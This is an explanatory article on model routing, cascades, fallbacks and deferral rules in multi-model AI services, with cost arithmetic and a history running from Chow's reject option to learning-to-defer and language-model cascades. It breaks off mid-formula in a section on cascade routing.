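# Model Routing, Cascades and Small Specialist Models in AI Services

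## What a multi-model AI service is and why operators build one

A multi-model AI service answers its users with several language models instead of one. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The companies that make these models usually sell a large one for hard work, a small one that costs far less and replies faster, and one or two in between. An operator who builds a product on them, such as a bank's help desk or a coding assistant, can send every request to the same model, but many now use several. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Of the systems already in production or pilot use, 59% combined several models and the rest used one.

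### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank runs its help desk on a small, a middle and a large model. A customer writes that a hotel has charged her card twice for the same night, once in euros. Her message first reaches a *gateway*, the single address where the bank's app sends all its requests. The gateway checks the app's credentials, enforces traffic limits and keeps a log. OpenRouter, which sells access to more than 400 models through one such address, distinguishes two jobs that people often confuse: the gateway provides access, and the router decides where each request goes.

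A *router* is a component that reads a request and chooses which model will answer it, before any model has answered. OpenAI put one into ChatGPT in 2025, and Microsoft sells one to operators on Foundry, its platform for running models. Microsoft's router analyses the whole request, including the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the descriptions of any tools the model may use, to judge what it asks for and how hard it is. The router then estimates which model in its pool would do best, and forwards the request. The operator decides how much quality the router may give up for a lower price. Microsoft says that in the default mode the router picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within roughly 1% to 2% of the best one for that prompt, and that in cost mode the range widens to 5% or 6%. The bank's router might rate a double charge in two currencies as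 too complex for the small model and pick the middle one.

The middle model writes a reply, which goes through an output check before the customer sees it. The check may include a *safety classifier*, a small model that detects prohibited or risky content in requests or answers, and simpler tests, such as whether the reply contains someone else's account number. If the reply passes, the gateway returns it. Although the customer sees what looks like one assistant, she has used a *routed system*, which consists of the router, every model it can send requests to, and the filters around them.

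A *cascade* is a sequence of models, usually ordered from cheap to expensive, in which the next model runs only if the last answer seems inadequate. The small model would attempt the hotel question first, and a *deferral rule* would decide whether to keep its answer or pass the request on. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), distinguishes cascades from routers by timing. A router chooses a model before there is an answer, using only the request and information about the models, whereas a cascade has an answer to inspect. However, a customer with a hard question waits for two or three models in turn, and the bank pays for the answers it discards. Production systems often combine routing and cascading.

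A *fallback* re-runs a request on another model after the first attempt fails or a filter blocks it. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, the operator lists models in order of preference, and by default any error moves the request down the list, including an outage, a rate limit, an overlong prompt or a moderation flag. Unlike an outage, a moderation flag depends on what the customer wrote. The guide's sample code puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and MythoMax L2 13B, a hobbyist's adaptation of an old Meta model, second. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a narrower fallback. Safety classifiers on the Claude 5 models can decline a request, and Anthropic's servers can then retry it on another Claude model, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page in the British AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software.

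A *refusal* is a response that declines a request, and an *over-refusal* is one that declines a harmless request by mistake. For example, a customer might ask how thieves copy bank cards so that she can protect her own, and get a lecture instead of an answer. If a service has three models behind one address, whether she gets an answer can depend on which model receives her question.

### Tiers and specialties

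The models in such a pool can differ in two ways that are easily confused. *Cost tiers* are general models that do the same kinds of work at different prices and levels of quality. A *task specialty* is one model's advantage over others on a particular kind of task, whatever the model's price. A *specialist model* is a model, often small, trained or adapted for one narrow task.

OpenAI's September 2026 price list contains all of these. GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna are cost tiers. A transcription model at $0.0045 per minute of audio is a specialist. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security work, is a specialist in a looser sense. It costs about three times as much per token as the general model listed beside it, so specialisation does not always save money. Small general models are also harder to classify. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, is a cost tier, but operators often use it as a specialist.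 Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends it for the narrow jobs of classification, summarization and request routing, and also for chat and simple coding.

### What a mix of models costs

Laboratories charge by the *token*, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. The operator pays one rate for input tokens, which include the customer's message, the instructions and the earlier conversation, and a higher rate for the output tokens the model writes. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed four current models. The table uses three of them (the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, costs half as much as Fable). It assumes that each request has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and that 70% of the traffic goes to the cheapest tier, 25% to the middle and 5% to the top.

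| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One request | Share of traffic | Cost within 1,000 mixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00045 | 70% | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.009 | 25% | $2.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.036 | 5% | $1.80 |

The average cost per request is

$$0.70 \times 0.00045 + 0.25 \times 0.009 + 0.05 \times 0.036 \approx \$0.0044,$$

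or $4.37 per thousand requests. Sending everything to Fable would cost $36 and sending everything to Sonnet $9, so the mix saves 88% against the first and about half against the second. A claimed saving therefore means little until one knows which single model it is measured against.

Haiku handles 70% of the requests but accounts for only 7% of the bill, while Fable handles 5% and accounts for 41%. If the router wrongly sends 1% of all requests to Fable instead of Haiku, the total bill rises by about 8%. Lowering Haiku's price would barely change the bill. A full cascade, in which every request starts at Haiku and hard ones escalate through Sonnet to Fable, would cost $4.95 per thousand requests, about 13% more than the router's mix, not counting the cost of judging the answers.

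This calculation overstates the saving from routing because it assumes that all requests are the same length. Hard requests tend to be longer, and large models often write long reasoning before they answer. If the hardest 5% of requests used five times as many tokens as the rest, the mix would cost $11.57 per thousand requests, 78% of it for Fable, and the saving against an all-Fable service would fall from 88% to 73%.

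### Why operators bother, and when they do not

Operators usually build a multi-model service because models differ widely in price. OpenAI's three tiers range from $0.10 to $10 per million input tokens, a hundredfold difference. *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, starts from the observation that using a single general model for every query wastes money, energy and computation on simple questions. Small models also reply sooner, and a service that can reach several models keeps working when one goes down.

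The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had further reasons for using several models. Some needed a speech model alongside a text model, and others paired a chemistry model with a general reasoning one. At least one ran old and new models side by side as a workaround, because an upgrade had broken workflows built around the older model's behaviour. But many of the teams saw little point in economising on models, because their agents saved the time of doctors and senior engineers, and the price of the best available model was negligible compared with those salaries.

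Technical problems can also outweigh the benefits of routing. *Smart routing for AI applications* (Lambert, 2026) describes a personal voice assistant in which Haiku 5.5 originally acted as a router, deciding whether it or Sonnet should answer. For many queries the decision took as long as the answer, and more than 80% of them went to Haiku anyway. Lambert switched to a cascade in which Haiku answers everything and can call a stronger model when a question needs one.

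Switching models during a long conversation can also raise the price of a reply. Laboratories give a steep discount on input that a model has recently processed and stored, but the discount is lost when a different model takes over. If Fable has already stored a conversation of 50,000 tokens, another 500-token reply from it costs about 3 cents, because it rereads stored text at $0.20 per million tokens. The same reply from Sonnet, nominally the cheaper model, costs about 10.5 cents, more than three times as much, because Sonnet must read the whole conversation afresh at $2 per million. Microsoft also warns that operators of a mixed pool can rely only on the prompt length that its smallest model can handle.

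### Two things that resemble routing

Many large models contain a component that engineers also call a router, and it does something else. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers of the network hold many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small gating network scores them afresh for every token. Only the best-scoring few run. In the notation of Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, the layer's output for a token $x$ is

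$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} G(x)_i \, E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $G(x)_i$ is the weight that the gating network gives it, and $k$ is the number of experts that run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models they studied, has 128 experts in such a layer and uses 8 per token. Others have more: *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. The design makes a very large network cheaper to run, although all of it must still sit in memory.

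An expert of this kind is a slice of one layer, so it cannot answer a question without the rest of the network. Despite their name, the experts also do not divide the work by subject. Wang and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects of a standard exam benchmark into nine fields, from mathematics to law, and compared the experts that each field relied on most. The overall overlap was about 0.87 in all three models they tested, on a scale from 0 (no experts in common) to 1 (exactly the same experts). *RouterInterp* (2026) reached a similar result with a newer model, in which text from different kinds of source spread across the experts with little sign of preference.

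Researchers still dispute whether experts specialise by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined single neurons instead of whole experts. The neurons that mattered most for a field overlapped by 58% to 74% between different samples from that field, but by only 15% to 24% between fields. So there is some specialisation by subject at the level of neurons. Whether or not whole experts specialise, an operator cannot buy one expert, test it alone or replace it with a competitor's, so a mixture-of-experts network counts as one model in a routed system.

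Load balancing can also be confused with model routing. Several companies may host the same model, and a gateway can spread requests among them without choosing between models. By default, OpenRouter moves hosts that had an outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue and picks among the rest with a weight equal to the inverse square of the price. A host that charges $1 is nine times as likely to get the request as one that charges $3. The customer gets the same or nearly the same model from either, as some hosts run compressed versions that perform worse. OpenRouter changes hosts automatically, but the operator must request fallback to a different model because, as OpenRouter puts it, this "changes which model answers".

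### What such services leave open

By November 2026 the catalogue page for Microsoft's *model-router* listed 43 models that a single router could choose from, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and others. The engineer Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as many specialised services instead of one general system. Whether this pool supports that picture depends on what the models in it are. If most of them are larger and smaller versions of the same general assistant, the router is choosing how much to spend on each request, and the number of models is very little evidence of specialisation.

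The pool of models also changes. In August 2026 InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft had refreshed the default set, so that operators on the standard settings gained two models and lost four they might have been using, with no new deployment or version number. Operators who had fixed their own list of models kept it, but the rest were answering customers with models whose refusals they had never examined. It is unclear what an operator can promise about a service's safety when the model may change from one answer to the next.

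## The rule for passing a case to another model, and its history

A cascade saves money only if its deferral rule sends the right requests to the larger model. If the bank's small model keeps a question that it gets wrong, the customer receives a bad answer. The bank pays for two wrong answers if the small model passes along a question that the large model also gets wrong. Engineers studied this decision long before language models existed, starting with machines that read printed characters. Early rules depended only on the model that already had the case. Later rules also depended on how well the next model or person would handle it.

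### Chow's reject option

In the 1950s C. K. Chow worked on character recognition at the Burroughs Corporation. Worn printing and noisy equipment made some characters hard to read, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow looked for the system that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. In a 1970 paper, Chow described the trade-off between errors and rejections in general terms.

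The rule follows from comparing two penalties, 1 for a wrong reading and $c$ for a rejection. If the most likely character is correct with probability $p$, naming it carries an average penalty of $1-p$. The machine should therefore reject whenever $1-p > c$, or equivalently $p < 1-c$. With $c = 0.1$, it names a character only if the probability of being right is at least 90%.

Chow also showed in 1970 how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. If the machine becomes slightly stricter, it also rejects the cases at the border, and the threshold gives their chance of being wrong. For example, if border cases are wrong 20% of the time, rejecting a further 1% of all cases removes 0.2 percentage points of error. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate at any threshold without anyone checking the answers.

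All of this assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. If it computes 95% for characters that it reads correctly only 70% of the time, it will keep many it should reject. The same weakness affects every later rule that relies on a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer.

### A cascade of 38 face detectors

Chow's analysis assigned a fixed penalty to rejecting a character and did not consider what happened to it afterwards. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) added a series of classifiers after the first one. Their program found faces in photographs by testing small windows at every position and scale. The 130 test photographs contained about 75 million windows and only 507 faces, so almost all the work went into windows without faces.

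Viola and Jones arranged 38 classifiers in order of size. Each classifier either rejects an image window or passes it to the next as a possible face, and a rejection is final. The classifiers use simple features that compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, since the eyes, for instance, are usually darker than the cheeks. The first classifier uses one feature, the second 10 and the fifth 50. All 38 together use 6,061, but the program evaluated an average of only 10 per window. A companion paper by Viola and Jones, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, reported that the average window went through fewer than two of the 38 stages.

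The cascade was much faster than a single classifier and raised far fewer false alarms. Viola and Jones had first built a single classifier with 200 features, which found 95% of faces, took 0.7 seconds per image and raised a false alarm on one window in 14,084. The cascade took 0.067 seconds per image. At a setting where it found 91.4% of the faces, it raised 50 false alarms in the test set, or about one in 1.5 million windows.

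Viola and Jones gave each stage a target for the share of faces it had to keep and the share of non-face windows it had to remove, and added features until it met both. They trained each later stage on the non-faces that the earlier ones had let through, so it specialised in the harder cases. Ideally, they would have chosen the number of stages, their sizes and their thresholds together to minimise the expected number of features per window, but they judged that problem too difficult.

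The thresholds had to be lenient because losses accumulate. If each of 38 stages lost 1% of the faces that reached it, only 68% would survive to the end. Passing an empty window to the next stage wastes a little computation, but later stages can't recover a discarded face. A cascade of language models can stop at any stage with any answer, not just "no face", but it has the same asymmetry. If it stops too early, no later model can correct the mistake.

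### Learning when to reject

Much of the work after Chow kept the idea of a threshold on the classifier's own score. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, proposed training two functions at once: a classifier $h$, which chooses between two labels, and a rejector $r$, which decides whether to use that choice. Writing $r(x)=1$ when the rejector turns case $x$ away, training should minimise

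$$\Pr[h(x) \neq y,\; r(x)=0] + c\,\Pr[r(x)=1],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. This is the rate of errors among the cases that the classifier keeps, plus the price of the rejections.

If the classifier could be any function, a separate rejector would be unnecessary, because Chow's threshold would already be optimal. But real classifiers come from a limited family, such as straight lines, and their scores can then be a poor guide to where the errors are. Cortes and colleagues demonstrated this with cases along a single line. The same problem could arise in a bank's fraud filter that looks only at the amount of a payment, flags everything above €500, and assigns higher confidence the further the amount is from €500. Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase, so suppose that half of all payments under €2 are fraudulent. The filter should hand those payments to a person, but they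 are among the payments it approves with the most confidence. A confidence threshold would instead hand over payments near €500. A separate rejector can learn to pick out payments under €2.

### Deferring to someone who can be wrong

A rejected payment still needs a decision from somebody. The constant $c$ treats whoever makes it as equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant with the actual loss of the next decision-maker. Their model either predicts or passes the case on, and training minimises the loss of the whole system:

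$$\sum_{i \in K} L_{\text{model}}(i) + \sum_{i \in D} L_{\text{next}}(i).$$

Here $K$ is the set of cases that the model keeps and $D$ the set that it passes on. $L_{\text{model}}(i)$ is the model's loss on case $i$, which measures how bad its prediction is, and $L_{\text{next}}(i)$ is the next decision-maker's loss on the same case. They called this *learning to defer*, and proved that learning with rejection is the special case in which the next decision-maker's loss is the same for every $i$.

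Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for melanoma and can send a patient to a doctor for more tests. The program is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so a rejection rule would send all those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should decide despite its low confidence. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should also defer less often for that group. In simulations with accurate, biased and inconsistent decision-makers, they found that learning to defer could make the whole system more accurate and less biased. They had to simulate part of the data because real decision data are hard to get.

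They noted that the decision-maker could be a person or a proprietary model that the developer cannot change. The second case applies to an operator who pays a laboratory for access to its large model.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, sought to minimise the total errors made by the classifier and the expert together, on problems with any number of labels. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on a case as the classifier's top label. Their main innovation was a way to train a system towards this rule using only a sample of the expert's past decisions.

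### The best rule for two models

An operator usually cannot retrain the models it buys, and the second model costs extra. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out the best deferral rule for this situation, where the operator can choose only the rule.

Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability that the first model answers request $x$ correctly, and $p_2(x)$ the same probability for the second. Calling the second model costs $c$, measured in errors. If $c = 0.1$, the operator considers ten extra calls a fair price for avoiding one wrong answer. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the request goes to the second model and 0 if the first model's answer stands. The quantity to minimise is the share of wrong answers plus the cost of the calls:

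$$R(r) = \Pr[\text{first wrong},\, r=0] + \Pr[\text{second wrong},\, r=1] + c\,\Pr[r=1].$$

Keeping a request costs $1-p_1(x)$ on average, and deferring it costs $1-p_2(x)+c$. The total is therefore what the operator would pay with no deferral at all, plus the difference between these two costs on every deferred request:

$$R(r) = \Pr[\text{first wrong}] + \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x)\,\big(p_1(x) - p_2(x) + c\big)\big].$$

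The rule has no influence on the first term. In the second, it can choose 0 or 1 separately for each request, so the total is lowest if it chooses 1 exactly when the bracket is negative. In other words, the cascade should defer when

$$p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c.$$

The rule passes a request to the second model when that model's chance of being right, $p_2$, exceeds the first model's, $p_1$, by more than the cost of calling it, $c$. An operator with a fixed budget, such as one who can defer at most 20% of requests, uses the same rule and sets $c$ to match the budget. The loss from a wrong decision in either direction is the distance between $p_2 - p_1$ and $c$, so mistakes on borderline requests do little harm.

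Earlier rules are special cases of this rule. If the second decision-maker is always right, $p_2 = 1$ and the rule becomes Chow's $p_1 < 1-c$. If deferral has no cost, $c = 0$ and it becomes Mozannar and Sontag's rule, apart from ties. For more than two models, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the best choice is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

Nobody knows $p_2(x)$ in advance. The operator could estimate it by running the second model and checking its confidence, but would then have paid for the call that the cascade was meant to avoid.

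### When low confidence is enough

The usual practice is to defer whenever the first model's confidence falls below a threshold, without considering the second model's accuracy. This rule is optimal if the second model has the same error rate on every request. For example, if the second model has a 95% chance of being right on every request and $c = 0.1$, the best rule is to defer when $p_1 < 0.85$.

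Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a confidence threshold matches the best rule even when the second model's error rate varies, as long as the second model adds most on the requests where the first is weakest. Suppose the small model answers 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, while the large model answers 99% and 80% correctly. The large model also does worse on hard questions, but its advantage grows from 4 to 30 percentage points, so deferring the low-confidence requests is still correct. Models in different cost tiers will often fit this pattern. A threshold also needs the small model's confidence to rank its answers correctly from least to most reliable.

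### How a specialist breaks the rule

A specialist is strong on some requests and weak on others, so its advantage need not grow as the first model's confidence falls. Suppose the first model is a general model, the second is a specialist, and $c = 0.1$. On request A, the general model is right with probability 0.4 and the specialist with probability 0.25. On request B, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.98.

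The specialist would lower the chance of a right answer on A by 0.15, so the cascade should keep A. On B it would raise the chance by 0.38, more than the cost of 0.1, so the cascade should defer B. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would instead defer A, where the general model's confidence is 0.4, and keep B, where it is 0.6. If both requests are equally common, the possible policies compare as follows.

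| Policy | Answers A | Answers B | Average chance of a right answer | Average cost, with errors at 1 and calls at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold of 0.5 | Specialist | General model | 42.5% | 0.625 |
| Never defer | General model | General model | 50% | 0.500 |
| Always defer | Specialist | Specialist | 61.5% | 0.485 |
| Best rule | General model | Specialist | 69% | 0.360 |

The threshold performs worse than having no cascade. Adjusting it does not solve the problem, because any threshold high enough to defer B also defers A. An operator using confidence alone can do no better than send everything to the specialist, at a cost of 0.485 instead of 0.360.

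Jitkrittum and colleagues produced the same failure with real classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first model was a small network trained on all the classes. The second was a larger network trained on every image of the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the other images. When it was trained on all the other images, taking its confidence into account brought almost no improvement over a threshold on the first model's confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the threshold passed it non-dog images that it could not recognise, and a rule that took account of both models did clearly better.

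Relying on the specialist's own confidence does not fully solve the problem either. A specialist trained only on dogs sometimes gave high-confidence answers for pictures that contained no dog. An operator with real specialists in its pool therefore needs a record of what each one is good at. This need matters later, when we ask whether routed services resemble Drexler's picture.

### Noisy labels and shifting data

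A confidence threshold can also fail when both models are general ones. In one experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues took CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes. The small model's confidence on them was low, so the threshold kept deferring them to the larger model, which was no help. A better rule leaves such cases with the small model and uses the larger one for others. The bank gets such requests too. If a customer asks whether the hotel will refund her by Friday, the small model's confidence may be low, but a large model has no information about the hotel's plans either.

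Confidence can also become misleading when the data change between training and use. In another experiment, 50 or 75 of the 100 classes had only 50 training images each, while the others had 500. The test used all classes equally. The larger network did better on the rare classes, so the cascade should have passed those images to it more often, but the small model's confidence did not identify them well enough. A bank would have a similar problem after launching a new type of account if its small model, trained on the old types, answered questions about the new one with the same confidence.

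### Learning the rule from examples

Since $p_2 - p_1$ is unknown, Jitkrittum and colleagues tried to predict it. They ran both models on examples with known answers and scored each example 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 if they did equally well. The average score for similar requests is $p_2 - p_1$. They then trained a very small network to predict the score from the first model's output alone. In use, the cascade calls the second model only if the prediction exceeds $c$.

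These learned rules beat the confidence threshold in the tests with the dog specialist, the random labels and the rare classes. They brought little or no gain when the second model was an ordinary, more accurate general model. When the specialist had been trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its errors were harder to predict, and one learned rule fitted its training examples closely but failed on new ones. If the first model's output doesn't help predict where the second will fail, the learned rule reduces to a confidence threshold. The rule also depends on the particular pair of models, so if a supplier replaces the second model, the operator has to collect the scores again.

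### Surrogate losses and what "consistent" means

The learned rule above minimises the squared error of its predictions, although the operator cares about the number of model calls and wrong answers. Training changes a network's parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change usually flips no decision, so the number of wrong answers stays the same and the training algorithm has no slope to follow. The standard solution in machine learning is to minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function used in place of the real one.

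A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it also minimises the real loss. With an inconsistent surrogate, even unlimited data and perfect training can produce the wrong rule. Squared error is consistent for the scores of 1, 0 and −1, because the prediction that minimises it is the average score, $p_2 - p_1$, which is the quantity the best rule uses.

It is harder to find a consistent surrogate when the classifier and the deferral rule learn together. Cortes and colleagues had one for two labels, but according to Mozannar and Sontag, an attempt to extend this approach to more labels had failed. Their own solution was to treat "defer" as one more label. The network assigns a probability $q$ to every ordinary label and to deferral, written $\bot$. If the correct label is $y$ and the expert answered $m$, the loss is

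$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\bot,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, this is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the expert was right, the network also gains by putting probability on deferral.

Suppose that for some case the label $y$ has true probability $\eta_y$ and the expert is right with probability $\pi$. The loss is then lowest at

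$$q_y = \frac{\eta_y}{1+\pi}, \qquad q_\bot = \frac{\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Both have the same denominator, so deferral gets more probability than every ordinary label exactly when $\pi$ is larger than the largest $\eta_y$. This is the best rule when deferring carries no penalty.

Training both parts together also lets a small classifier neglect the cases that the expert handles well and use its limited capacity on the others. In an example that Mozannar and Sontag constructed with two groups of cases, a simple classifier trained alone on both fits neither group, while the same classifier trained jointly leaves one group to the expert and learns the other properly. An operator who rents finished models cannot train them jointly in this way.

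### Several experts

More recent theory covers the choice among several experts, which can be people or models. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguished two versions of the problem. In the single-stage version, a classifier and its deferral rule are trained together. In the two-stage version, all the models already exist and only the rule for choosing among them has to be trained, as with an operator's pool of models. Each expert has a cost for each case, which can reflect both the expert's errors and its price.

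Consistency, as defined above, assumes that training can search every possible function, but training a real network cannot do this. Mao and colleagues therefore sought two more guarantees that hold for the limited family of functions an engineer uses. The first is that minimising the surrogate will find a rule with zero loss if the family contains one. The second is a bound on how far the real loss can be from its best value, given how far the surrogate is from its own. Earlier surrogates for several experts were consistent and had such bounds, but lacked the zero-loss guarantee for costs based on errors. In the two-stage version, Mao and colleagues obtained all three properties for two experts, and for more experts under additional assumptions. In the single-stage version with several experts, their zero-loss proof does not cover the logistic loss, the most common choice for training classifiers.

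The zero-loss case will be rare, because every call costs something and no model in the pool can answer some requests correctly. The bounds matter more in practice, and Mao and colleagues also derived tighter ones for data with little noise. These guarantees apply to classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes free text, so a cascade of language models first needs a way to estimate whether an answer is right.

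## Cascades that try a cheap language model first

The deferral rules above need a probability that the first model's answer is correct. A classifier supplies one along with its label, but a language model writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole reply $y$ with $n$ tokens to a request $x$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

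This product shrinks as the reply gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a reply of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.60 and a reply of 100 tokens 0.006. A threshold on this product would escalate almost every long reply, good or bad. The product also depends on the wording. "The hotel charged you twice" and "You paid the hotel twice" mean the same thing, but the model splits the probability between them.

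### Reading the token probabilities

Averaging the model's confidence over the tokens in its output can overcorrect for length. When *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on FLAN-T5, a family of small Google models, the cascade escalated too many short translations, partly because the model was less certain about early tokens than later ones.

An average can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the bank's small model writes a 20-token reply in which 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the refund amount has a probability of 0.3. The geometric mean is still 0.93, although the amount is probably wrong.

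Gupta and colleagues therefore looked at the whole spread of token probabilities. The lowest probability was good for detecting repetitions and garbled characters, a higher quantile worked better on other tasks, and no single quantile was best on every task. They trained a small network on all the quantiles, plus the sum and the average, to predict when the large model would be right and the small one wrong. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, ranking answers by the sum alone did 13% worse than escalating at random, while the network did 15% better. On several other tasks, the sum did about as well as the network.

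### Other ways to judge a draft

Many laboratories do not reveal token probabilities to their customers, so an operator may have to judge an answer by its text. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) trained a separate scorer, a version of DistilBERT much smaller than any language model in the cascade, to predict from a question and an answer how likely the answer was to be right. A search procedure then picked three models from a pool of 12 and set their order and score thresholds, all within a budget.

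One task was to tell from a news headline which way the gold price had moved. The cascade sent each headline to GPT-J first and kept the answer if its score was above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. The cascade cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was slightly more accurate, which was possible because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of all headlines. The saving at equal accuracy was 98% on headlines, 73% on a legal task and 59% on questions about a passage.

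The headline task had four possible answers and the legal task two, so both were close to ordinary classification. Chen and colleagues also needed labelled examples that resembled the queries the system would later receive. In *RLCascadeRouter*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested FrugalGPT with 13 models on ten benchmarks. It scored 66.4 on average, against 65.1 for GPT-5 alone, but cost almost exactly as much.

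*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) has the small model check its own draft instead of training a scorer. The model receives the source text, the question and its answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. It does this several times, and the share of "correct" verdicts serves as the confidence score. In one example, the source text dated Shen Nong's first tea to about 2737 B.C., but the model answered 1990, then rejected that answer when checking it.

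These verdicts are unreliable, so Aggarwal and colleagues added a decision procedure that learns from as few as 50 examples what the verdicts imply about each model. On questions about research papers, it learned that very low confidence often meant no model could answer, so it kept the small model's draft instead of calling GPT-4. The team reported cutting costs by over 50% at comparable quality. The self-check needs a text to compare the answer with. The bank could check a reply against the customer's list of transactions, but it would have no such text for a general answer about how card fraud works.

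A model can also state its confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this method on educational assessment. A cascade of two Claude models cut costs by 76% and median latency by 61% compared with always using the large one. The difference in scoring agreement was not statistically significant, but the data could not rule out a loss of 0.039 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. According to *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026), stated confidence scores often cluster near 1, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold.

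Another signal is whether the small model agrees with itself. The operator asks it the same question several times, with some randomness, and escalates if the answers differ. Comparing answers is easy when they are numbers or letters, but free-text replies first have to be grouped by meaning, which requires another judge. The check also misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

All these methods judge the draft, but the best deferral rule depends on how much the second model would improve it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteLMT*, measured the difference this makes in translation when 30% of requests could go to the large model. Sending the requests with the worst small-model translations, identified with perfect knowledge of their quality, raised the quality score of those requests by an average of 16.7 points. Sending the requests that actually improved most raised it by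 19.5 points, and sending random requests raised it by 5.8. Even a perfect judge of drafts would therefore have missed about a seventh of the possible gain, because some sentences are hard for both models.

### What a second call costs

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheap model, $c_2$ the cost of the strong one, $s$ the cost of judging the draft, and $e$ the share of requests that the cascade escalates. The average cost per request is

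$$C = c_1 + s + e\,c_2.$$

The cheap model runs on every request, including the ones that end up with the strong model. If judging is free, the cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone only when

$$e < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

If the judge costs $s$, the limit falls to $1 - (c_1+s)/c_2$. Aggarwal and colleagues assume that a self-check costs as much as the draft, since the model must read the same long text again. The table uses $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 10$, so the strong model alone costs 10.

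| Share escalated | Cost with free judging | Cost with a self-check at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 11.5 |

Published savings sometimes leave out the cost of calling the small model first. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes a cascade that extracts camera settings and similar details from the search queries of a photo-management system. The large model cost 3.02 times as much as the small one, and the paper reports a saving of 31%. But its cost formula counts only one model call per query, although the small model has to run first to produce the uncertainty score. The reported average cost of 2.08 implies that about 53% of queries went to the large model. Counting both calls for those queries raises the average to 2.61 and reduces the saving to about 13%.

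Average waiting time follows the same equation, but some customers wait much longer than the average. If the cheap model takes 1 second and the strong one 10, a cascade that escalates 30% of requests takes 4 seconds on average. Customers with hard questions wait 11 seconds, which is longer than if the bank had used the strong model from the start. The bank also can't show customers the cheap model's draft while the model is still writing it, unless the bank is willing to withdraw the text later.

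### Skipping and reordering models

A fixed cascade wastes a call when a request is obviously too hard for the first model. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proposed *cascade routing*, which can start with any model and, after each answer, either stops or selects the next model to run.

At each step, the method considers every set of models that includes those it has already run. The estimated cost of a set $M$ is the sum of its models' costs, and its estimated quality is the expected quality of the best answer among them. It chooses the set with the highest value of

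$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \in M} \hat q_i(x)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{i \in M} \hat c_i(x),$$

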